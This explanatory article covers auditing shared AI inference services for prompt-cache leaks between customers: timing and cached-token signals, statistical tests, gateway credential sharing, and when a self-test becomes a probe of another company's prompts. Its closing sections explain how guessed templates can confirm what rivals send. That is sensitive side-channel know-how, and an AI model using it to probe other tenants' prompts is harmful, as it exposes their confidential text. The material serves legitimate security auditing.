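# Testing a paid AI service for leaks between customers: ethical and legal limits

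## What can leak between customers of a shared AI service?

Most companies that use a large language model pay an inference service, a provider that runs the model on its own machines and answers customers' requests over the internet. Each customer organisation is a tenant that shares the provider's infrastructure with many others, so a law firm's requests may pass through the same processors and memory as those of a hospital or a games studio. A tenant sends a prompt, the text the model is to work on, which may contain a draft contract, a patient's history or unreleased source code. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but sharing hardware can still leak information. For example, if the law firm's request makes another tenant's request run faster, that tenant can learn something about the law firm just by timing its own requests. Security researchers call an unintended signal like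 this, which reveals information the system does not output directly, a side channel.

Up to four parties have a stake in whether such traces exist. The customer running a test wants to know whether outsiders can detect its prompts. The provider wants to reuse computation wherever it can to save money, but it also has to keep its customers from spying on each other. The other customers take no part in the test and will probably never hear of it, but they don't want anyone to learn what they send. The fourth party, when there is one, is a gateway that forwards its users' requests to several inference services. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), users of the gateway OpenRouter log in with their OpenRouter credentials, and OpenRouter passes each request to a provider under its own credentials. The provider's customer is then the gateway, and the provider may know nothing about the gateway's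 users.

### How prompt caching works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before answering, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token, called key-value states, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These states are the same whenever a stretch of text and everything before it are the same, so a service can store them and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching. According to its developer guide, OpenAI caches the computed states, not the tokens, and the model still generates a new answer each time. A customer can therefore learn that another prompt began with the same text, but doesn't receive a copy of that prompt.

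The proviso about earlier text is why only a matching beginning counts. In models of the usual design, each token takes account of all the tokens before it and none of those after it, so changing a word changes every later state but leaves the earlier ones usable. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, cuts a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a short fingerprint, computed from the block's own tokens and the previous block's label. Two prompts therefore have the same labels up to the block where they first differ, and different labels from there on.

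Suppose a customer sends "Summarise the attached supply contract for the board." A later prompt, "Summarise the attached supply contract for our auditors," shares its opening with the stored one, and the service can reuse the work up to the word "for". A third prompt, "For our auditors, summarise the attached supply contract," has the same words as the second but a different opening, and gets nothing from the cache. (Real services would ignore sentences this short. OpenAI's current models need at least 1,024 tokens before they cache anything, and the minimum in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide runs from 512 to 4,096 depending on the model. The openings that matter are long ones, such as an application's standing instructions or a pasted document.)

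A cache hit occurs when the opening of a request matches a stored prompt and the service reuses the stored computation. The customer can notice a hit from the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Processing a long prompt accounts for much of that delay, and a hit removes most of the processing. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured a delay of 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it, for an opening of 2,119 tokens on a small model and a single Nvidia A100 processor. In *Prompt Caching 101*, a guide for OpenAI's developers, Jaiswal reports a reduction in delay of up to 80% for prompts over 10,000 tokens.

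One fast reply proves little, however. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume only that the average time to first token is lower for cache hits than for misses of similar length. Individual times also vary for reasons unrelated to the cache. NVIDIA's guide, *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache*, lists network delay, calls to outside tools, and batching, in which a request waits while the service assembles a group to process together.

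The timing gap between cache hits and misses also varies. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured it across several models and processors in *CacheSolidarity*. The gap widened with longer shared openings and larger models, narrowed on faster hardware, and nearly disappeared when many requests arrived at once. For a model with half a billion parameters, it was negligible throughout. Finding no timing difference at a busy hour therefore does not establish that the cache is private.

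Stored entries also expire, so a hit is evidence only of recent use. Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes by default and an hour for customers who pay more. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes on its newest models, and its guide gives 24 hours as the maximum for any model.

### Who shares the cache

Whether this matters to a customer depends mainly on the cache scope, the group within which a service shares cached prompts. Gu and colleagues distinguish three scopes.

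Under per-user caching, a user's request can match only that user's own earlier prompts, so the cache reveals nothing about anyone else. Under per-organisation caching, a request can also match a colleague's prompt, so an employee could in principle discover that someone else in the company has been sending a particular document. This could be a problem if access to the document is restricted. Gu and colleagues call this risk slight, since the organisation decides who its members are. Under global caching, anyone with an account could learn that some customer has recently sent text with a given opening.

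A hit discloses only the matching stretch of text, not who sent it. Whoever is measuring must already have that text or be able to guess it, but this requirement gives limited protection. Addagada points out that confirming a guess takes far less effort than recovering unknown text, even on the same cache in the same configuration, so a cache that resists reconstruction may do nothing to prevent confirmation. Confirmation alone can be damaging. For example, a rival who holds a leaked draft agreement might learn whether anybody is still working on it. Researchers have also reconstructed prompts on unprotected test systems.

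The text at risk often contains personal details. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector over four public collections of prompts. It flagged personal details in 19% to 27% of the prompts in three collections of chats and assistant logs, and in 76% of those in a collection written for training models. These figures are the tool's estimates, not human judgements. Applications usually add material to what a user types before calling the model, such as today's date or documents looked up for that user, and NVIDIA warns that a cache hit can reveal this added text as well.

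According to the guides quoted here, OpenAI and Anthropic now keep each organisation's cache separate. OpenAI also does not share caches across regional processing boundaries. On its own platform, Anthropic also separates the caches of workspaces, the subdivisions a customer can create inside its account. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which resell Anthropic's models, Anthropic promises only separation by organisation. Two departments that rely on workspaces to keep their prompts apart would lose that protection if they bought the same model through either reseller.

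A gateway creates a larger risk of leaks because it sends all its users' requests under its own credentials. The provider in effect treats whoever holds the account as the organisation, so all the gateway's users share a per-organisation cache. Fahey found cache hits between separate OpenRouter accounts in late 2025, but none between separate accounts that used the same providers directly. Sun and Xiao add that resellers and ordinary applications have the same structure. If a company builds a chatbot for its clients on a single account, those clients share a cache too. OpenAI suggests that such companies attach a separate key to each client's requests, which helps prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing".

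Caches match prompts in different ways, so a tester should find out which kind the service uses. Some applications and gateways store finished answers and return one when the same complete prompt arrives again. Others use what Addagada describes as a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is close in meaning to an old one. A semantic cache can therefore produce a hit for a prompt that shares no wording with the stored one, and separating its users requires a different technique from the one that works for caches that match prompt openings.

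### Signals besides speed

A customer may be able to detect a cache hit without measuring response times. Many services charge less for cached tokens, and to account for the discount they report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. OpenAI's field for this is cached_tokens and Anthropic's is cache_read_input_tokens. The count reveals a hit directly, without the noise in timing measurements, and shows roughly how much of the prompt's opening matched. (On older models OpenAI rounds the figure down to a multiple of 128; on newer ones it is exact.) A check that relies only on timing or only on token counts can miss a leak. When Fahey sent prompts to the provider Groq through OpenRouter, the response times did not pass a strict statistical test, but the token counts revealed the hits. Fireworks, another provider in that study, supplied no usable token counts, but timing revealed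 the sharing.

Sun and Xiao identify further effects that can reveal a cache hit. The bill may show a discount, and other cached data may stay in memory longer. Requests queued behind a hit also finish sooner. In their experiment on an otherwise idle machine, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Disguising the speed of the hit itself would therefore not stop the leak. Sun and Xiao tested only engines they ran themselves, so it is unknown how far the effect carries over to commercial services. If a service keeps each organisation's cache separate, the effect leaks nothing between organisations, because they share no cache hits.

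Another customer of the same service can observe all these signals. Other signals are visible only to somebody who can watch the network between a customer and the provider, such as an internet company, a government agency or the operator of a café's wifi. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) sorts the known side channels of chatbots into cache timing, inference timing and packet patterns, and the last two are visible mainly to someone watching the network. Inference timing leaks arise from shortcuts in generating the answer. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one step, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text.

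Packet patterns arise because most services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but hardly changes its size. McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) recorded encrypted answers from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones, using only packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means that every target conversation ranks above every unrelated one. After the researchers reported this, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length filler to answers sent this way. On one Microsoft-hosted model, the filler lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques, though not from better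 ones.

The channel still exists. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges and identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had answered, where guessing would give 10%. They also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to about 77% of the time. But they ran the models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. The figures show how much information the packets carry, but an eavesdropper facing a whole company's mixed traffic would do worse.

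A customer can test the network channel without involving any other tenant's data, by recording its own encrypted connection while it sends its own prompts. The recording shows what an eavesdropper would see. Testing a shared cache is more delicate, because the cache may hold what other tenants have sent.

### Why a customer would test at all

A company that sends confidential material to an inference service cannot inspect the provider's machines. It has only the provider's documentation, a contract, and the behaviour of its own requests to go on. Documentation has been inadequate before. Gu and colleagues observe that a provider may cache prompts without announcing it, or announce it without stating the scope, and when they audited 17 providers in 2024, they found caches shared globally across customers at seven. Today's guides are much more explicit, but they describe only the provider's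 side. A gateway between the customer and the provider can undo a correctly built separation without either company noticing, as Fahey argues happened with OpenRouter. The customer can check the whole path its prompts take only by testing it.

The same measurement can also be used to spy. In a self-test, the tester controls every account and wrote every prompt whose traces it looks for. A probe is a request meant to reveal whether, or what, another organisation has sent. The two can look much alike to the provider. NVIDIA advises operators to watch for high volumes of near-duplicate prompts, which a careful self-test also produces. Two practices from security research therefore matter to testers. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing when to publish. Gu and colleagues, for example, gave the providers 60 days before releasing their findings.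 A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects researchers from legal action if their work meets stated conditions.

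## How can a customer test for leaks using only its own accounts?

The tester opens two accounts, sends a prompt from one, and checks whether the prompt can be detected from the other. Gu and colleagues developed a statistical audit based on this idea in 2024, and later tests of commercial services have adapted their design. The audit needs only response times, so the tester doesn't have to know how the provider built its cache.

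### Two accounts and a random string

The test uses two accounts, A and B. Account A sends a long string of random letters separated by spaces. If the service caches prompts, it now stores the computation for that string. Account B then sends a string with the same beginning, and the tester records the time to first token. For comparison, B also sends a new random string of the same length, which cannot match anything in the cache. The tester repeats this a few hundred times with new strings. This produces two sets of response times, one for strings whose beginning A had already sent and one for strings that nobody had sent.

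Gu and colleagues call account A the "victim" and account B the "attacker", but the researchers controlled both accounts and did not spy on anyone else.

Random letters make good test prompts. A letter with a space in front of it is a single token for most models, as Fahey explains, so the tester can set the prompt's length exactly. No other customer will have sent the same string, so a cache hit can only come from the tester's own prompts. The strings have to be new in every cycle because B's requests leave entries in the cache too. If B sent the same string twice, the second request could be fast even if A had never sent it.

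The choice of accounts determines which cache scope the test examines. If A and B are the same account, a difference in speed shows only that the service caches prompts and that timing reveals it. If they belong to two users in one organisation, a difference shows that colleagues share a cache. To show that outsiders share one, the accounts must belong to separate organisations. A second API key, the secret code that a program sends with each request to identify its account, is not always enough, because all the keys in an OpenAI organisation lead to the same cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a customer who wants an additional OpenAI organisation has to ask the company to create it.

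Account A may also have to send its string several times. A large service runs many copies of a model, each with its own cache, and B's request may go to a copy that never received A's. Gu and colleagues had account A send the string up to 25 times before B's turn, to raise the chance that B's request would reach a copy that had stored it.

### Telling a cache hit from luck

Response times vary so much that two sets of them will differ even if the service has no cache. The audit therefore starts from a null hypothesis, which it uses a statistical test to try to rule out. The hypothesis is that A's earlier requests made no difference, so both sets of times come from the same distribution. This is a reasonable starting point because B's two kinds of request are otherwise alike. Both are random strings of the same length, sent from the same account to the same model.

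The audit compares the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each delay, such as half a second, the tester takes the share of possible hits whose responses had begun by then and subtracts the same share for the fresh strings. The largest difference, D, is the test statistic. The test is one-sided because slower responses to the possible hits would not be evidence of caching.

The customer then converts the lead into a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. For two sets of n times each, a standard approximation is p ≈ exp(−nD²), where D is the lead at its widest. Suppose that after half a second 70% of 250 possible hits have begun to answer, against 40% of 250 fresh strings, and that this is the widest lead. Then D is 0.3 and p is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in six billion. With only 50 strings of each kind, the same lead would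 give a p-value of about 0.011, or one in 90.

A few stuck requests can badly distort an average, although comparing averages would be simpler than using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. One reply that takes ten seconds longer than usual raises the average of 250 replies by 40 milliseconds, about as much as a cache hit saves on some services. The same reply has little effect on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which counts it as one slow reply among 250.

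Gu and colleagues declared a detection only when p fell below 10⁻⁸, a far stricter threshold than the 0.05 common in the social sciences. They had good reason to be strict, since they were testing 17 companies and publishing the results by name. If they had tested each company once at a threshold of 0.05, and none used caching, they would have had a 58% chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

Gu and colleagues also ran more than one test per company, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. They divided theirs by three, and by a further two where they had two sources of timing for the same requests, such as the tester's own clock and a processing time reported by the provider. The strictest threshold was therefore about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. This correction only slightly increases the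 lead a test needs. By the approximation above, a test with 250 samples needs a lead of about 27 percentage points to reach 10⁻⁸, and about 28 points to reach the corrected threshold.

The strict threshold means the audit misses smaller effects. A lead of 20 points would give a p-value of roughly 1 in 22,000, which most people would find convincing, but the audit would still record nothing. A company checking one provider for its own purposes makes no public accusation, so it could reasonably treat a p-value below 1 in 1,000 as a warning and repeat the test with fresh strings. If the second run gives the same result, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

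This arithmetic doesn't help if something besides the cache differs between the two sets. A tester who measured the fresh strings in the morning and the possible cache hits at night would mostly be measuring how busy the service was. Fahey therefore alternated the two kinds of request, so that a slow spell on the network affected both. Randomizing their order within each cycle would be even safer.

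### What the audit costs

In the most expensive version of the test, account A sends 25 priming requests per cycle, and account B sends one request that could produce a hit and one with a fresh string. Each of these 27 requests is 5,000 tokens long, so a cycle uses 135,000 tokens and 250 cycles use 33.75 million. At the models' 2024 prices of 5 to 25 cents per million tokens, the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

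Priming accounts for nearly all of that. With one priming request per cycle, the total falls to 3.75 million tokens and the cost to less than a dollar. A tester can therefore start with one request per cycle and pay for more priming only if they find no leaks.

Prices have changed since then, and some services now charge extra for storing a prompt. According to the *Prompt Caching* guide from OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to AI providers, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens written to the cache on GPT-5.6 and later models. Nearly all the fresh strings in an audit are written to the cache, so they cost up to a quarter more. The repeated priming requests may cost less, since many will be cache hits, which are discounted. On an expensive model, the bill could still be many times the 2024 figure, so it is worth setting a spending limit before starting.

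### What the 2024 audit found

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching. They detected it at eight, seven of which shared their caches across all customers.

The 2024 list is no longer a reliable guide to which services leak. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, report that providers responded to these results by restricting sharing to a single account, such as an organisation, workspace or project. At OpenAI, the sharing between customers affected only an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for use in search, and the company has since fixed it.

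Even a test confined to the tester's own data can reveal something that the provider regards as confidential. In many embedding models, every token's representation depends on the whole text, so a different ending would change all the stored numbers and prevent a cache hit on a shared beginning. Gu and colleagues observed such hits with OpenAI's embedding model and took this as evidence that it was a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots. OpenAI had not made this public.

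### What a negative result leaves open

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, cached prompts, but it was among the nine providers where the audit detected nothing. The timing test gave a p-value of 0.75, meaning that a lead at least as large as the one observed would turn up in three out of four runs even if caching had no effect. With 250 samples, that corresponds to a lead of only about three percentage points. The timings alone are not enough to tell whether the time saved was too small to notice beside the ordinary variation in response times or whether something else in the service masked it.

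The figure of 8 in 17 is therefore a minimum. A test may detect nothing because the service has no cache or keeps accounts apart. It may also detect nothing because the string was too short to be cached, the stored entry had expired, B's request went to a different copy of the model, or a cache hit saved too little time to show.

The best safeguard is a positive control, a version of the test that should succeed. Before comparing separate accounts, the tester sends both strings from the same account. If this produces a clear difference and the test with two accounts doesn't, that is good evidence that the service separates the accounts. If the control fails too, the tester has learned nothing about isolation.

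A tester can also check whether prompt length visibly affects the service's response times. Sun and Xiao did this in *Isonomy* on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using only their own random text. They compared prompts of at least 98,000 tokens with prompts of 64 tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the time to first token distinguished long prompts from short ones with a score above 0.99 at Anthropic and Google and 0.79 at OpenAI. A score of 0.79 means guessing right about nine times in ten. Timing is still a usable signal in 2026, but because the long prompts were so large, the check gives little indication of whether a saving of 4,000 tokens would show.

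The same experiment is relevant to the queueing effect described earlier, in which a hit speeds up the requests waiting behind it. Sun and Xiao sent short requests just before and after the long ones and found no change in their timing beyond measurement noise at any of the three companies. A customer testing similar services can reasonably focus on the request that might hit the cache and ignore the requests around it.

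### How a gateway undoes the separation

By late 2025 many providers kept each organisation's cache separate, and Fahey wanted to know whether that separation still held when customers connected through a gateway. The gateway OpenRouter replaces each customer's key with its own, so a law firm and a games studio that both use it look like one organisation to the provider. The two can therefore share a cache even when the provider's separation works as designed.

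Fahey tested this between 12 November and 8 December 2025 with three providers: OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Requests went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's credentials, or through OpenRouter with the user's own credentials from the provider. On each path, the test ran once with a single account in both roles and once with two separate accounts, making six arrangements per provider. The single-account runs were the positive controls.

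The design follows the 2024 audit, scaled down in some ways. Each arrangement had 250 sample pairs, and account A sent its string only once per pair. The strings were 4,096 tokens long, and B's matching string differed from A's only in the last 205 tokens. Fahey paused for half a second between requests and kept the threshold of 10⁻⁸.

Fahey's main addition was to read the token counts that some providers return. Fahey counted these as a detection when, for more than half of the possible hits, the provider reported cached tokens amounting to over 90% of the shared beginning. Either signal was enough on its own. The table shows which signals revealed cache hits in each arrangement.

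| Path to the provider | Provider | One account in both roles | Two separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Groq | Timing and token counts | None |
| Direct | Fireworks | Timing | None |
| Direct | OpenAI | Token counts | None |
| OpenRouter's credentials | Groq | Token counts | Token counts |
| OpenRouter's credentials | Fireworks | Timing | Timing |
| OpenRouter's credentials | OpenAI | Token counts | Token counts, in 4.8% of requests |
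| User's own credentials, through OpenRouter | Groq | Token counts | None |
| User's own credentials, through OpenRouter | Fireworks | Timing and token counts | None |
| User's own credentials, through OpenRouter | OpenAI | Token counts | None |

The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own credentials, even though their requests still passed through OpenRouter. This suggests that the shared credentials were the cause, since changing credentials would probably have made no difference if OpenRouter's own software had been storing prompts.

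### How strong the CacheProbe evidence is

The evidence is much stronger for some providers than for others, and it is clearest for Fireworks. For separate accounts using OpenRouter's credentials, the timing test gave p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, corresponding to a gap of about 36 percentage points between the two sets of times. Timing also passed the threshold in all three single-account runs, so the test could evidently detect a Fireworks cache hit. For separate accounts on the other two paths, p was 0.61. Fahey writes that Fireworks reports no token counts, yet the results list a detection by token counts in one Fireworks run.

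Fahey reports that 100% of the requests between accounts on Groq hit the cache. This figure covers only the requests for which Groq reported a count, and Fahey does not say how many there were. If Groq reported a count for only 20 of the 250 requests, the result would be much weaker evidence of how often sharing occurs than if it reported one for all 250. Either result would still show that sharing occurs, since nobody else could have stored those random strings.

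In the direct test with a single account, Groq took longer on average to answer requests that should have hit the cache (0.766 seconds) than fresh strings (0.460 seconds). The difference still passed the threshold and counts as a detection by timing. A few very slow replies may have raised the average while most hits were fast, in which case the detection is sound. Or the test may have been two-sided, so that a slowdown counted as much as a speed-up, but Fahey does not specify this. A two-sided test can show that the two sets of requests differ, but a cache should make replies faster, not slower. The token counts confirm that Groq was caching, so the conclusion holds, but the timing result adds little support.

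Another Groq result shows why the threshold matters. In the direct test with separate accounts, the supposed hits averaged 0.292 seconds and the fresh strings 0.432, with a p-value of 0.0083, which would count as a leak by ordinary standards. Fahey writes that the p-values for these direct tests ranged from 0.13 to 0.69, but this one falls outside that range. No token counts indicated sharing, and chance alone would produce a p-value this low about once in 120 tests. The result is probably a fluke, but a customer who got it would do well to repeat the test.

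The OpenAI result fails the study's own standard for detection. Only 12 of the 250 requests between accounts (4.8%) reported a cache hit, far below the required half, and the timing test found nothing (p = 0.61). Fahey should therefore have recorded no detection. But the standard is poorly suited to this kind of evidence. A fresh random string of thousands of letters cannot be in the cache unless the tester put it there, so even one correct report of a hit between accounts proves some sharing. All 12 hits came through OpenRouter, and the direct test reported none. If the two paths had leaked equally, the chance of that split would be 1 in 4,096.

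The rate may have been low because most of B's requests went to servers that had never received A's string. OpenAI spreads requests over many servers, and Fahey primed the cache only once per pair. More priming requests, as in the 2024 audit, might have raised the rate considerably.

The negative results for OpenAI depend entirely on token counts. None of its three single-account runs passed the timing test, even though caching was working, according to the counts. As with DeepSeek, timing could not have revealed sharing between accounts, so the p-values for separate accounts are not evidence for or against it. The study also covered only one model per provider, and a different model from the same company might have behaved differently.

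### Later tests with four requests

Sun and colleagues repeated the OpenRouter comparison in 2026 and found the same thing. Their version relies on token counts and needs only four requests:

1. Account A sends a new random string.
2. Account B sends the same string.
3. Account A sends it again.
4. Account B sends an unrelated random string.

If the accounts share a cache, the service reports cached tokens only for requests 2 and 3; if their caches are separate, it reports them only for request 3. Request 3 is the positive control. If the service reports no cached tokens for it, the service never stored the string or has already discarded it, and the result is inconclusive. Request 4 helps identify services that report cached tokens for everything. On one route to a Grok model, for example, Sun and colleagues saw 163 cached tokens reported for a string that nobody had sent before, so treating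 any figure above zero as a leak would have raised a false alarm.

With OpenRouter's credentials, account B got a cache hit on account A's string in all five trials. When the users supplied their own credentials, B got no hits in five trials, although A's repeat hit the cache every time. This also rules out the possibility that the provider shares one cache among all its customers, as seven providers did in 2024, because users with their own credentials would then have hit each other's strings too.

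To see how common the sharing was, Sun and colleagues took the 28 eligible commercial models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily rankings between 26 July and 1 August 2026. They chose the list before testing anything, so they could not favour models that leaked. Twelve models showed sharing between accounts on at least one route, one showed none, eleven gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The twelve carried about a third of the traffic to the models on the list, or 7% of all OpenRouter traffic. These percentages reflect the models' popularity, not the share of requests anyone could have detected, since a popular model may have several routes and only some may leak.

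The recorded tests used 156 requests, which cost 66 cents in total. Token counts keep the cost this low because a single clear hit on a random string is conclusive, whereas a timing test needs hundreds of samples to separate a hit from noise. If a provider doesn't report token counts, the tester has to use timing and measure how long the first piece of the answer takes to arrive. When Sun and colleagues examined 380 older timings of complete answers, they could barely distinguish hits from misses, with a score of 0.518 where random guessing would give 0.5.

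OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report but does not appear to have answered it publicly. As of December 2026, its guide explains how to save money through caching and read the token counts, but does not mention whether accounts share a provider's cache. A customer who wants to know has to test for sharing, or else supply its own credentials and check that this keeps its cache separate.

### Other gateways

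OpenRouter is the best-known case, but companies that want their own gateway often install an open-source one. Sun and colleagues examined five: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None assigns each customer a separate provider credential unless the operator configures it to. When two customers shared a credential, all five let one detect the other's strings, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

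Buying more credentials doesn't necessarily keep customers separate. Three of the five gateways choose a credential separately for each request, so one customer's prompts spread across all the operator's credentials and are held in more caches. An operator who wants separation has to tie each customer to a credential and stop the gateway from switching to another when a request fails.

Large gateways can also run out of separate caches. A credential separates customers only if the provider treats it as a separate cache domain. Anthropic's own platform allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway that serves more than 100 customers from one organisation cannot give each its own cache.

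Separation can vary even within a single gateway. In Sub2API, the connection to OpenAI-style services passed on the same cache label for both customers, so they shared a cache. The connection to Grok created a different label for each customer, which kept them apart. Sun and colleagues also placed one gateway behind another and found that the inner gateway could overwrite the label the outer one had added, which brought the sharing back. A company therefore has to test the particular model and route it uses, and test again after changing either.

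### How many trials are enough

A negative result needs many more trials than a positive one. Sun and colleagues calculate that five trials without a hit are compatible with a true rate of sharing as high as 52%. Some leaks are much rarer. On the default routes of two services running Sub2API, the researchers saw hits between accounts in 2 of 9 valid trials on one and 1 of 8 on the other. At a rate of 1 in 8, five trials would miss the leak about half the time.

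Gateways with several credentials are one source of such intermittent leaks. Accounts A and B share a cache only when the gateway chooses the same credential for both. If it chooses at random among ten credentials, that would happen in one trial in ten, and a tester would need 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. At the 4.8% rate that Fahey found for OpenAI, the tester would need 61 trials. If 250 trials produce no hits and every control works, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.2%. A negative result can only set an upper limit like this one, and only for the route and time tested.

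### Settings that can spoil the test

A badly configured test is more likely to miss a real leak than to report a false one. Anthropic's models cache a prompt only if the request turns caching on, so a tester who leaves out the setting will see no cache hits at all. A gateway may also send accounts A and B to different providers without the tester noticing. OpenRouter tries to keep each account's conversation with one provider, but it tracks this separately for each account. Naming the provider in every request prevents this mismatch.

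Cache labels, such as the keys that OpenAI lets customers attach to their requests, can also affect the result. If A and B attach different keys, the test may show a separation that customers without keys don't have. At one provider, Sun and colleagues found sharing in all five trials when both accounts used the same credential and label, and in none of five when only the label differed. Both test accounts should use the same labels as the company's real application.

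A tester using the four-request version could also mistake a gateway's store of finished answers for a provider's cache. Fahey's design avoids this because the two strings have different endings. With identical strings, the tester should check that each request reached the provider and received a new answer.

Where the model allows it, limiting each answer to one token is a better way to save money than cancelling the request after the first token. OpenRouter warns that a provider's token counts usually arrive only at the end of an answer. A cancelled request therefore loses that evidence, and usually the discount as well. Fahey had to choose an older OpenAI model because OpenRouter would not accept the one-token limit for some newer ones.

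Finally, the tester should decide before starting how many trials to run, which failures to repeat and what will count as a hit. Sun and colleagues made these decisions before their main runs and kept every miss and inconclusive result in the record. Without a set number of trials, a tester might continue until a chance result looks like a leak, or stop at the first clean result and miss a leak that appears one time in ten.

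## When does a test become a probe of someone else's prompts?

A customer sends a 3,000-token document to an inference service and checks how many of its tokens came from the cache. This is a self-test if the document is a string of random letters that the customer's other account sent a minute earlier, and a probe if it is a leaked copy of a rival's standing instructions. The difference lies in whose text the tester is looking for, and often only the tester knows that. The request has the same format, costs the same and returns the same kind of answer either way. Sun and colleagues point out that their four-request test works just as well with a confidential system prompt, a purported leak or a particular document in place of the random string. A hit would then suggest that the prompt is in use, that the leak is genuine, or that somebody is working on the document.

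### From one account to a stranger's text

The table orders the possible tests by how much they can reveal about other people.

| Test | What a hit reveals | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The service caches prompts | The provider |
| Two accounts in one organisation | Colleagues share a cache | The provider and the tester's own organisation |
| Two organisations that the tester controls | Separate customers share a cache | The provider or gateway |
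| A second organisation that has consented | The same, for an account the tester doesn't run | The provider or gateway, and the partner as far as it agreed |
| A widely used public template | Some other customer uses the tool | Other customers as a group |
| A guess at a named company's prompt | Somebody recently sent that text | Probably that company |
| An attempt to recover unknown text | What somebody wrote | That customer and anyone the text mentions |

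The choice of test text matters even inside one organisation. An employee who looks for a draft redundancy plan instead of a random string may learn that management has one.

A tester who controls two organisations can show that unrelated customers share a cache. A partner organisation can still help when a gateway holds several credentials, because a single pair of accounts may then give an unrepresentative result, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their OpenRouter survey. A partner with its own account supplies an independent pair. The tester is then looking for something another organisation sent, but with that organisation's knowledge and consent.

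A test becomes a probe of other people's prompts when the tester sends a public template, because a cache hit may then come from a customer who has not agreed to the test. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode put long, fixed instructions before the user's input. Sun and colleagues collected 17 publicly available examples. An outsider could exactly reproduce at least the first 1,559 tokens of each, more than the 1,024 that many services require for caching. On a gateway with millions of users, someone is bound to be using each tool, so a hit reveals almost nothing about anyone. If only three customers share the cache, a hit means that one of the other two uses the tool. The harm is usually slight, but a random string would also have shown that the cache is shared, without involving either of them.

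Guessing at a named company's prompt targets that company. Fahey warns that competitors could learn whether a company uses particular prompts or workflows, which would be corporate espionage even if they never recovered a full prompt.

Recovering unknown text is much harder. Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice on the commercial services they audited in 2024, and the successful attacks described in *From Models to Services* (2026) were on open-source serving software. Sun and colleagues later recovered eight consecutive words through one commercial route, choosing each from four possibilities, but found no commercial setting where they could reliably recover arbitrary text. They had written the eight words themselves and sent them from an account they controlled, so even research into recovery doesn't require anyone else's prompt.

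Sun and colleagues suggest a defensive use of the test that doesn't fit neatly into this order. A company can plant a unique string in its own confidential instructions and later check whether the string appears in a cache where it should never be. The company wrote the text, but finding it there might mean that someone else has copied and sent it. In that case, the check probes someone else's prompt, although the company has a much better claim to the answer than a rival would.

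### How much a hit tells the tester

A hit can come from the tester's own earlier request, somebody else's request or a faulty reading. Using random strings practically rules out somebody else's request. Each letter in the audit's strings is one of 52, counting capitals, so the chance that the first 15 letters match any given string is 52⁻¹⁵, or about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁶. Even if the cache held a trillion other random strings, the chance of matching one of them would be about one in 55 trillion. Services also need a match far longer than 15 tokens to produce a hit. If the unrelated control string produces no hit, a hit on the test string points to the tester's own other account.

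A guessed template is different, because somebody else may well have sent it. Suppose a consultant holds a leaked copy of a company's template and thinks there is a 20% chance that another customer has sent it recently through the same gateway. Suppose also that the test detects the template 80% of the time when it is in the cache, and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it isn't. (All three figures are invented for illustration.) Bayes' rule, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence, gives the probability after a hit:

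(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.160 / 0.168 ≈ 95%

Among 1,000 such guesses, 200 would be templates that somebody has sent, and the test would detect 160 of them. It would also give eight false alarms among the other 800, so 160 of its 168 positive results would be correct.

A prober also learns something about other customers from a miss. The template would have been in the cache in only 40 of the 832 expected misses, so a miss lowers the consultant's estimate that it was cached from 20% to about 5%.

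The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the consultant had thought the chance was 1%, a hit would raise it only to about 45%. Good guesses are therefore the most revealing, and competitors, former employees and others who already know a lot about the target are best placed to make them.

The 95% is the probability that someone sharing the cache sent the text, not that a particular company did. But if only one company is likely to have the template, a tester can probably still infer who sent it, especially when few customers share the cache.

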